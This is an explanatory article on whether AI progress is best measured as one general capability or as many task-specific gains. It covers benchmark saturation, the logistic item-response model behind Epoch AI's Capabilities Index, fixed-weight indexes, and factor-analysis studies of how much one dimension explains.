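# Measuring AI progress as one general capability or as many task-specific gains

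## What it means to measure AI progress with one number

Artificial intelligence (AI) models tend to improve on many tests at once. A release that does better in mathematics usually does better in programming and general knowledge as well. Researchers can track each kind of task separately or combine the results into one number for general capability, a single underlying quantity inferred from a model's scores on many tests. Which approach is more useful depends on how much the gains share a cause. One number captures most of the progress if a model gets better at mathematics because it has become more able in general. But if its developer worked on mathematics and programming as separate projects, the number only averages task-specific gains, which are improvements on one kind of task that do not carry over to others.

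Both records start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score models, usually by the percentage solved. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, GPQA Diamond asks PhD-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified requires a model to fix bugs in real software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, an organisation that compiles benchmark results, points out that each benchmark gives only a narrow picture of what AI can do. Most benchmarks are also useful for only a short time.

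### Why single benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is informative as long as better models score visibly higher on it than worse ones. It is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, but this is weaker evidence of saturation, since a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or an unflattering result.

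*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation. For each, it divided the gap between the best model's score and the fifth best's by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce on a finite set of questions. If the result is R, the saturation index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the standard error and close to 0 when it is large. The method counts a test of 400 questions as only 20, the square root, so that huge tests do not dominate. If the top model on that test scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%, the index is about 0.95. If the fifth scores 70%, it is about 0.03.

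On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, the range that Akhtar and colleagues label high or very high saturation. This count is uncertain. The index measures how closely the leading models' scores cluster, whatever their level, so it can also pick out benchmarks on which those models are all stuck at a middling score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. And when they changed the discount for test size, about four in five benchmarks moved to a different category, mostly a neighbouring one, although the ranking from most to least saturated stayed much the same. Still, saturation seems to be widespread and to start early. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% already counted as saturated, against 55% of those older than five years, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* similarly reports that benchmarks tend to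 saturate within one to three years.

Saturation can be good news, because models that solve nearly all of a valid test can do the task it measures. But it makes trends over five or ten years harder to study, because no single test covers the whole period. The old tests are too easy for current models, and older models would score close to zero on the new ones.

Analysts get round this by linking tests through the models that took more than one. Suppose models A and B both took an old test, and B and C both took a new one. B's two results show how much harder the new test is, so an analyst can compare A with C even though they share no test. The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers and test items on one scale of ability and difficulty. Epoch AI explains that educational researchers developed it to compare students who had sat different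 exams. The theory's best-known use on AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI fits to results on about 40 benchmarks.

### The curve between ability and score

To put models and tests on one scale, an analyst needs a rule for turning ability into an expected score. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

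C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above, 98.2% at four and 99.3% at five.

Equal steps in ability therefore produce unequal steps in score. Moving from zero to one unit above the difficulty adds 23 percentage points, while moving from four to five adds about one. Models may still be improving steadily when their scores on a benchmark have flattened near the top, and a sudden jump in the middle of the range need not mean that progress has sped up. Epoch AI fits one such curve to each benchmark in its index. If the curve is steep, a small gain in capability takes models from failure to near-perfect scores and the benchmark soon saturates,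 while a benchmark with a shallow curve separates models over a wider range of capability.

The formula makes the strong assumption that a single value of C applies to every benchmark, so a model cannot have one capability for mathematics and another for programming. Epoch AI's own summary of the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, concedes that this is over-simplified. How serious the simplification is depends on how closely scores on different tests correlate, a question psychologists had argued about for a century before anyone asked it about AI.

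### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, at 0 they have no linear relation, and at −1 they lie exactly on a falling straight line. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the standing of boys at a preparatory school in four subjects, in music, and in a test of telling apart two nearly identical tones.

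| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Boys who did well in Classics also tended to do well in mathematics and even in hearing small differences of pitch. There were exceptions, such as the school's best musician, who was far from the top in his studies. Spearman noted that a correlation leaves room for such cases and can even be used to predict how many there should be. His sample was small, with the main result for this school based on 22 children.

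Spearman noticed that the numbers in the table shrink from left to right and from top to bottom with hardly an exception. He called this order a hierarchy and explained it by supposing that each test draws on something common to all the tests and something specific to itself. Two tests then correlate only through the common part, so their correlation equals the product of their separate correlations with it. If Classics correlates with the common part at 0.9 and music at 0.7, the two should correlate with each other at 0.63. Psychologists now call the common part the general factor, or g, the one statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores across tests. Spearman wrote of a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature for later work, and the possibility that it was a group turned out to matter.

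AI models show the same pattern of positive correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treated models as the pupils and benchmarks as the school subjects. All 28 pairs of its eight benchmarks correlated positively, at values from 0.42 to 0.96. The data cover only 39 models, and more than half of the scores are missing. Unlike Spearman's boys, who were contemporaries, the models came out over several years, and the later ones are better at nearly everything, which probably inflates the correlations.

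### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who speak of AI's general capability may be claiming that scores on different tasks are correlated, that a single underlying ability causes the correlation, or that one number is enough for forecasting. Evidence of the correlation is often treated as evidence for the other two claims, but it supports them much less than it appears to.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that correlations between tests do not establish the mechanism that produces them. He made up ten tests and scored imaginary boys on each by adding up certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 each counted towards several tests but never more than five, so nothing was common to all ten. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share divided by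 the square root of the product of the number of dice in each. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244.

Thomson and his students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, to stand for a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor. The result should be near 1 if there is such a factor, and it was 1.04. Thomson also calculated the correlations for a second set of tests, in which 19 dice did count towards every test. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to begin telling them apart.

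The same explanation could apply to AI. Answering a physics question, fixing a program and solving a puzzle might each draw on a different small set of skills, such as careful reading, recall, arithmetic and checking one's work. If these sets overlapped enough, every benchmark would correlate with every other, even if no skill was common to all. Krakauer adds two sources of correlation that Thomson had no reason to consider. Developers train their models on much the same text from the internet, and they work to raise scores on benchmarks they know about.

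None of this disproves a general ability. Thomson warned his readers against concluding that it was a fiction, and said the mathematics left its existence an open question. He had also picked his arrangement of dice by hand, so the experiment shows that overlapping skills can produce what looks like a general factor, but not that they commonly do. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, a review of the rival explanations, reports that a century of research has brought no agreement on where g comes from in humans. It also describes evidence that Thomson's side has trouble explaining, such as pairs of plainly related memory tests that correlate only modestly. *A Gaggle of g's*, a later look at the dispute, describes it as largely one-sided, with Thomson and his supporters doing most of the attacking. The causes of a general factor in AI models are debated separately.

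One number may forecast AI progress well even if no single ability lies behind it. If developers fund progress on every kind of task at a steady rate, the average score will rise steadily, and extrapolating it will give correct forecasts for as long as the spending lasts. Even if there is a real general ability, that would not guarantee good forecasts of anything outside the tests. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an index built from benchmarks measures a propensity to score well on benchmarks, which may be a distorted picture of what people want to know about.

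Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field, and that a straight line on the index need not mean a straight line in other measures. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Forecasting task length from the index also assumes that this relationship holds, and it could change. Comparing models with people on a single scale is harder still, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, addresses this by giving every test-taker four abilities instead of one.

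### AlphaGo, language models and what is at stake

AI has made both kinds of progress. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Averaging its results with those of the translation and image-recognition systems of the day would have given a number that predicted none of them. With large language models, by contrast, a single training procedure produced gains on many language tasks at which specialised systems had previously been best. Developers trained the models to predict the next fragment of text in large, lightly filtered collections of web pages.

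Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses this contrast to describe two possible worlds. ("Claudiness" is a pattern of strengths typical of Anthropic's Claude models.) In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all developers can do is improve that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both. Evidence from early language models does not settle which world we are in today, because developers now also invest heavily in specialised training data, such as simulated work environments for particular industries. That spending would make most sense if gains on one task did not carry over to others, but it is also possible that they carry over well and developers buy the data anyway.

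The difference affects what to measure. In a deep world, a few hard, well-made benchmarks would be enough, because they would all measure the same underlying ability. In a contingent world, a company that wants to know whether a model can handle its accounts has to test it on accounts, since a high score in mathematics is little evidence that it can.

In the deep world, a developer should invest in whatever raises the common ability and expect individual skills to improve as a result. In the contingent world, it has to pay for each improvement on each benchmark, so its budget and the supply of suitable training data determine how broad its models become.

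Expectations differ most for tasks that nobody has trained models on. If progress comes from a deep general ability, performance on these tasks should improve along with the rest, and a forecaster could predict progress in a field without knowing whether any developer was working on it. If abilities are separate, performance on these tasks would lag until someone paid to include them in training. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers could cover this way, so it expects broad improvement to continue even if abilities are separate, but only while growth and investment keep supplying the resources.

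## How many benchmarks are combined into one score

Testers never run every model on every benchmark, so a single score per model has to come from a table in which most cells are empty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself under consistent conditions. The rest come from outside sources, which often tested different models with different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and runs its steps. The paper excludes models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. It also excludes results from scaffolds built for one benchmark, such as the many for SWE-bench Verified, because those results would not be representative of a model's capability.

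### Fitting the curve

The researchers use the logistic curve described above, which they write as

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function and α is the slope. The 255 unknowns to estimate are one capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts each model's score on each benchmark it took. It subtracts these predictions from the real scores, squares the differences and adds them up. Then it repeatedly adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make the total as small as possible. This is called least-squares fitting, and it takes a few seconds on this much data. The researchers also add a penalty for extreme values, known as regularization. Without this penalty, a benchmark on which every model scored 0% would have no best-fitting difficulty,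 because a higher value would always fit slightly better.

Suppose an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4. The capabilities in this table are the paper's estimates.

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 80% |
| o3 (high reasoning setting) | 2.51 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 46% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 30% |
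| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 6% |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 3% |

GPT-5 is 0.35 above the benchmark's difficulty. Multiplying 0.35 by 4 gives 1.4, which the curve converts to a score of 80%. GPT-4.5 is 0.21 below the difficulty, and the same calculation gives 30%. The benchmark barely separates GPT-4 from Claude 2.0, so the evidence for ranking those two has to come from easier tests.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because the predictions depend only on α(C − D). Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes makes GPT-5's figure 2 × 0.70, which is still 1.4. The researchers therefore fixed the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit of capability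 is the improvement that would take a model from 50% to 73% on WinoGrande. When they repeated the fit with other benchmarks in its place, the estimates changed very little.

### Comparing models that share no test

The curve can also be used to calculate the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty from the model's score. If the model scores p, its capability is ln(p / (1 − p)) / α above the benchmark's difficulty, or below it if the result is negative. When the same model has taken two benchmarks, an analyst can subtract one gap from the other to estimate how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

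Suppose an old model scores 60% on an old test and a new model scores 80% on a new test, and both tests have a slope of 4. A third model scores 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one. This places it 0.55 above the old test's difficulty and 0.21 below the new test's, so the new test is 0.76 units harder. The new model is 0.35 above the new test's difficulty and therefore 1.11 above the old test's. The old model is only 0.10 above the old test's difficulty, so the new model is about one unit more capable, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The curve also predicts that the new model would score 99% on the old test, so running that test would add little information.

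Linking two tests through one model makes the comparison sensitive to that model's scores. If the third model had scored 95% on the old test instead of 90%, the new test would look 0.95 units harder, and the estimated gap between the other two models would grow by about 0.19, a third of the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. In the real data, many models connect each pair of tests, so errors partly cancel, but the slopes must also be estimated, and each needs several scores. The researchers therefore required a minimum number of scores per model. When they relaxed this requirement, the estimates stayed similar overall, but more models came out with implausibly high or low capabilities.

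### From the raw scale to the ECI

Epoch AI produces the ECI by fitting the same curve to newer data. Its *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41, and its *Methodology* says that the fit uses Bayesian statistics. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, where the original least-squares fit gave only a single best value. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range, along with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions behind the fit hold.

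As a last step, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

In the paper's estimates, the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81. With that figure, one raw unit is about 24 ECI points, GPT-4 scores 125 and GPT-4.5 scores about 137. Scores on the live index differ somewhat because it uses newer data. Epoch AI sets the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by definition, so those two have no error bars, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

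Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increment as the step from 115 to 130. The original paper gives this objection some support. The researchers also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead of the S-curve, and it predicted held-out scores about as well. The two shapes put different distances between the same pair of scores near the ends of a benchmark's range, so the data do not fully determine the spacing between models, though their order is probably more secure.

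Each benchmark's weight in the ECI is set by the fit rather than by hand, and depends heavily on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4. But their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A score on ARC-AGI therefore gives a more precise estimate of a model's capability. Epoch AI also assumes that scores are less noisy near 0% and 100%. Under this assumption, a score's influence is roughly proportional to α²p(1 − p) / s², where α is the slope, p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI has about seven times the influence of WeirdML on a model near their shared difficulty. On any one benchmark, a score of 95% has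 about a fifth of the influence of a score of 50%.

This is also why Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. If nearly every available test is too easy or too hard for a model, it gets no ECI until it has enough scores on better-matched tests.

A specialized model can satisfy the rule and still get a low ECI. Suppose four benchmarks all have a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, and a model scores 90% on the mathematics benchmark and 20% on each of the others. The least-squares fit gives the model a single capability value, 2.17, which predicts its average score of 37.5% on all four benchmarks. That value is only slightly above GPT-4.5's, but the model's mathematics score is higher than the 80% that the curve predicts for GPT-5.

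Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, each of which needs at least two benchmarks in its field. Epoch AI explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well on other tests.

### Averages with fixed weights

A simpler method is to average the scores using weights chosen in advance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a prominent example, the company's Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, current in November 2026, covers nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, a guide to the measure, lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is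 26.05, and the official score is 26.0.

Anyone can check that average, and the company tests all models under identical conditions, which avoids the mixture of scaffolds in the ECI's data. But a plain average doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the tests, so every model's score falls when the company replaces an easy test with a hard one.

In January 2026, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index replaced MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 with harder tests. The top score fell from 73 to 50, although no model had got worse. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes the drop as a deliberate recalibration to leave room for future improvement. By November, after repeated changes, none of the nine tests was still in the form used in version 4.0. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that an update to its graders and to one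 of the tests had slightly raised scores. Claude Opus 5 then led with 63. A chart joining January's 50 to August's 63 would not show how much of the rise came from better models, revised tests or new weights. The totals are comparable only within a version, or if the company runs older models on the new suite. The ECI deals with a new test by estimating its difficulty from models also run on the old ones.

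Fixed weights also reflect a judgement about what matters. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets different weights for different professions, based on how often each capability comes up in real work. In the finance and accounting index, for example, tool use and multi-step work make up 30% of the score and business knowledge makes up 25%.

Some tests don't produce a percentage, so an index maker must also choose how to convert their scores before averaging them. AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, produces a chess-style Elo rating based largely on comparing two models' work at a time. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a share of the maximum with the formula (rating − 500) / 2000. A gain of 200 rating points adds 10 percentage points to the test score and, at the test's 15% weight, 1.5 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead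 would double that gain. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that the ECI leaves out tests scored with Elo ratings because it needs scores between 0 and 1. This avoids an arbitrary conversion but excludes some tests of open-ended work.

### What the choice of benchmarks does to the result

Item response theory normally uses item-level data, which record whether each test-taker got each question right. The Rosetta Stone model uses only the average score on each benchmark. Many benchmarks have no public item-level results, and the researchers preferred covering a wide range of tasks to having finer detail on fewer of them. This choice causes some of the method's weaknesses, but others would remain even with item-level data.

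Because the model uses one score per benchmark, the result depends on how test-makers group their questions. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the model would count it twice. In the example of the specialist, splitting the mathematics benchmark would leave five scores, two of 90% and three of 20%. Their average is 48%, and the estimated capability rises from 2.17 to 2.28, which is enough to overtake Claude Opus 4 even though no answers have changed. With item-level data, each question would count once, however the test-makers grouped it.

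That would create a different problem, since MMLU has about 16,000 questions and could outweigh much smaller tests. One possible remedy is a hierarchical model, which accounts for how questions are grouped into benchmarks and benchmarks into subject areas. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues) proposes such a framework for AI evaluations.

Item-level data would also help with faulty questions. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score only about 90%. The curve assumes a ceiling of 100%, so at a slope of 4 it places that model 0.55 above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable the model is. Analysts with item-level results could look for questions that strong models miss as often as weak ones, then check them and remove the faulty ones. With averages alone, they can at best estimate a ceiling below 100% for the whole benchmark. Guessing causes a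 similar distortion at the bottom, because a model that guesses at random gets about 25% on a four-option test. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* corrects for this by starting each benchmark's curve at its guessing rate, and suggests adding ceilings as a next step.

Item-level data would only partly help with new benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where many combinations of difficulty and slope fit equally well. If a model with a capability of 2.6 scores 3%, the difficulty could be 3.0 with a slope of 8, 3.5 with a slope of 4, or 4.3 with a slope of 2. The researchers think their fit probably overestimates difficulty in such cases. Item-level results would let them estimate the difficulty of questions that some models can already solve, but they couldn't tell a question slightly beyond today's models from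 one far beyond them until a stronger model solved one of the two. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again.

More detail about the existing questions would not correct for missing subjects. The researchers acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Of the five that Epoch AI ran itself, three are mathematics tests (FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME). A developer that improves its models' mathematics will therefore gain more on the combined score than one that makes an equal improvement in a field with fewer tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* expresses interest in adding benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

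Developers may also train for particular benchmarks, or publish only their best results. To check for this, the Rosetta Stone paper compared nine benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported with ten that none had, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the same benchmarks produced a difference at least that large roughly one time in five. The test therefore found no firm evidence of gaming, though with so few benchmarks it could easily have missed a modest amount. Epoch AI has since mentioned some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tune for benchmarks more aggressively than others. If so, the index understates how far those models trail proprietary ones.

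The choice of benchmarks can matter a good deal for individual models' scores, but it affects the average pace of progress less. The four-axis project's one-number version of the ECI gave different values from Epoch AI's. It used a larger set of benchmarks but left out eight that people find easy. It also included human test-takers and scored each reasoning setting of a model separately, whereas Epoch AI takes the model's best result on each benchmark. When the Rosetta Stone researchers dropped benchmarks at random and refitted their statistical model 100 times, the typical estimate of annual progress was 0.54 units, against 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. But every subset came from the same collection, so this test could not reveal an error that the whole collection shares, such as its lean towards mathematics.

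## How much of the variation in scores one factor explains

The ECI fit gives every model a single capability number, whether or not one number describes its scores well. To check whether it does, researchers estimate how many separate dimensions a table of scores contains and how much of the variation the largest one explains. Their estimates of the largest dimension's share range from a third to about nine tenths. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured it and which models they sampled.

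### How to count dimensions

Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, called the first component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible without correlating with earlier ones, until none is left. Analysts usually rescale the scores before the analysis so that every benchmark has the same spread and contributes one unit of variation.

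Suppose every pair among k benchmarks correlates at r. The first component's share of the variation is then

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.6, the first component explains 80% of the variation in scores with two benchmarks, 68% with five and 61% with 27. Even two uncorrelated benchmarks give 50%, so the percentage means little without the number of benchmarks. Real correlations differ from pair to pair, and the first component then explains at least as much as it would if every pair had the average correlation.

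Factor analysis models each score as the sum of a common part and a part specific to the test, as Spearman did with school marks. The common part is a factor multiplied by a loading, which (with a single factor and rescaled scores) is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that factor analysis accounts separately for errors peculiar to one benchmark, such as a confusing prompt, while principal component analysis treats all variation as common and so includes those errors in the components.

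Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to Artificial Analysis data on the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explains 75% of the total variation in scores. This figure is the average of the ten benchmarks' squared loadings, each of which is the share of variation in that benchmark's scores that the factor explains. GPQA Diamond had the highest loading, 0.943, which gives a share of 89%. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had the lowest, 0.768, which gives 59%.

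An analyst also has to decide how many dimensions are real. Even random numbers produce a first component that is larger than the rest, because any finite sample varies more in some directions than in others by chance. In parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, the analyst generates many random tables the same size as the real one and keeps only the real components that are larger than their random counterparts. In the data of Haznitrama and colleagues, one factor met this criterion.

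That result does not rule out a second ability. With 156 models and ten benchmarks, the largest random component explains as much variation as about 1.5 benchmarks. In Kearns's dataset, with 4,395 models and 19 benchmarks, the figure is about 1.1. A modest second dimension could therefore fail the test in the smaller sample but pass it in the larger one.

### Studies of earlier language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. They used the Hull method, which balances how well a solution fits against how complex it is, to choose the number of factors. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variation), language modelling, or predicting the next fragment of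 text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

These figures don't rule out a dominant factor, because they are not comparable with the share of a first principal component. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors after extracting them. Rotation is a standard step that redistributes the variation among the factors so that each is associated with its own group of tasks, without changing how well the factors together fit the data. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, the first principal component of the same scores would have accounted for at least about 58% of the variation.

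Their better evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). A single number can't represent a change that improves one ability and damages another. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the fit was poor, at 0.70 on a standard index where social scientists usually want at least 0.90. However, a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks.

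A larger sample gave a stronger general factor. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 open models and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They first tried to group the tests by abilities that psychologists distinguish in humans, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the fit was not acceptable. They settled on a general factor that loaded on every test and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Model size explained only about a quarter of the differences between models on that factor.

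Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. Base models have been trained on text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first component was close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

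The 77 models belonged to 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, whose members share a training recipe. Within a family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds about the same amount to the component for small and large models. The same amount of compute produced different levels of capability in different families. The first component is therefore a useful common scale for models with different recipes, but because it rises with compute, some of the 80% reflects the inclusion of both small and large models in the sample.

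A component that explains little of the variation in scores can still matter for a particular use. When Ruan and colleagues predicted how well models would act as agents, carrying out tasks over several steps, they found that programming ability mattered most. A forecaster who kept only the first component would have lost much of the information about programming ability.

### Larger samples and newer tests

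Kearns had by far the largest sample, 4,395 open models with scores on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. The first component explains 62% of the variation in scores (an eigenvalue of 11.7 out of 19). Parallel analysis suggested keeping five factors, although with so many models even minor factors pass the test.

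Kearns then compared several factor models. In the simplest, which assumed a straight-line relation between ability and score, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests share. Kearns argues that this factor largely reflected model size. He supports this with a version that accounts for size and also converts the scores with the inverse of an S-curve. In that version, no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

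The comparison doesn't establish that size was responsible, because the conversion alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. When Kearns fitted a version with the conversion but no information about size, the largest factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

Another of his experiments suggests that the common dimensions carry more than size. Kearns hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it. He compared predictions from size alone with predictions from capabilities estimated on the other 18 tasks. Size alone gave larger errors on all 19 tasks. (Kearns's own way of estimating capabilities did better on average than the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.)

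Newer and more varied benchmarks also rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI compared 15 of them using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests order models, regardless of the gaps between scores. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

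The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 matters more than either figure. If mathematics tests measure a distinct mathematical ability, they should correlate more strongly with one another than with coding tests. They do, but not by much. The individual correlations are imprecise, however, because some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. With five models, the correlation between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring models would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

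### Where one number predicts badly

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures how much a single capability explains by fitting curves to benchmark scores and comparing the model's predictions with the real scores. The average R², the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The model was fitted to these same scores, so the figures show how well one number summarises known results, and predictions for new ones could be worse.

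Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and less for images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse.

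Epoch AI found a related pattern with principal component analysis, on largely the same data. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, with positive weights of similar size on its main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant in parallel analysis, and the remaining components were no larger than noise would produce. These are the benchmarks with the most weight in the second component:

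| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

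A model gets a high value on this component if it does better than its general level would suggest on the first four tests and worse on the last three. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Greg Burnham, who wrote the analysis, called the component "Claudiness". He takes the component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agents and code did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

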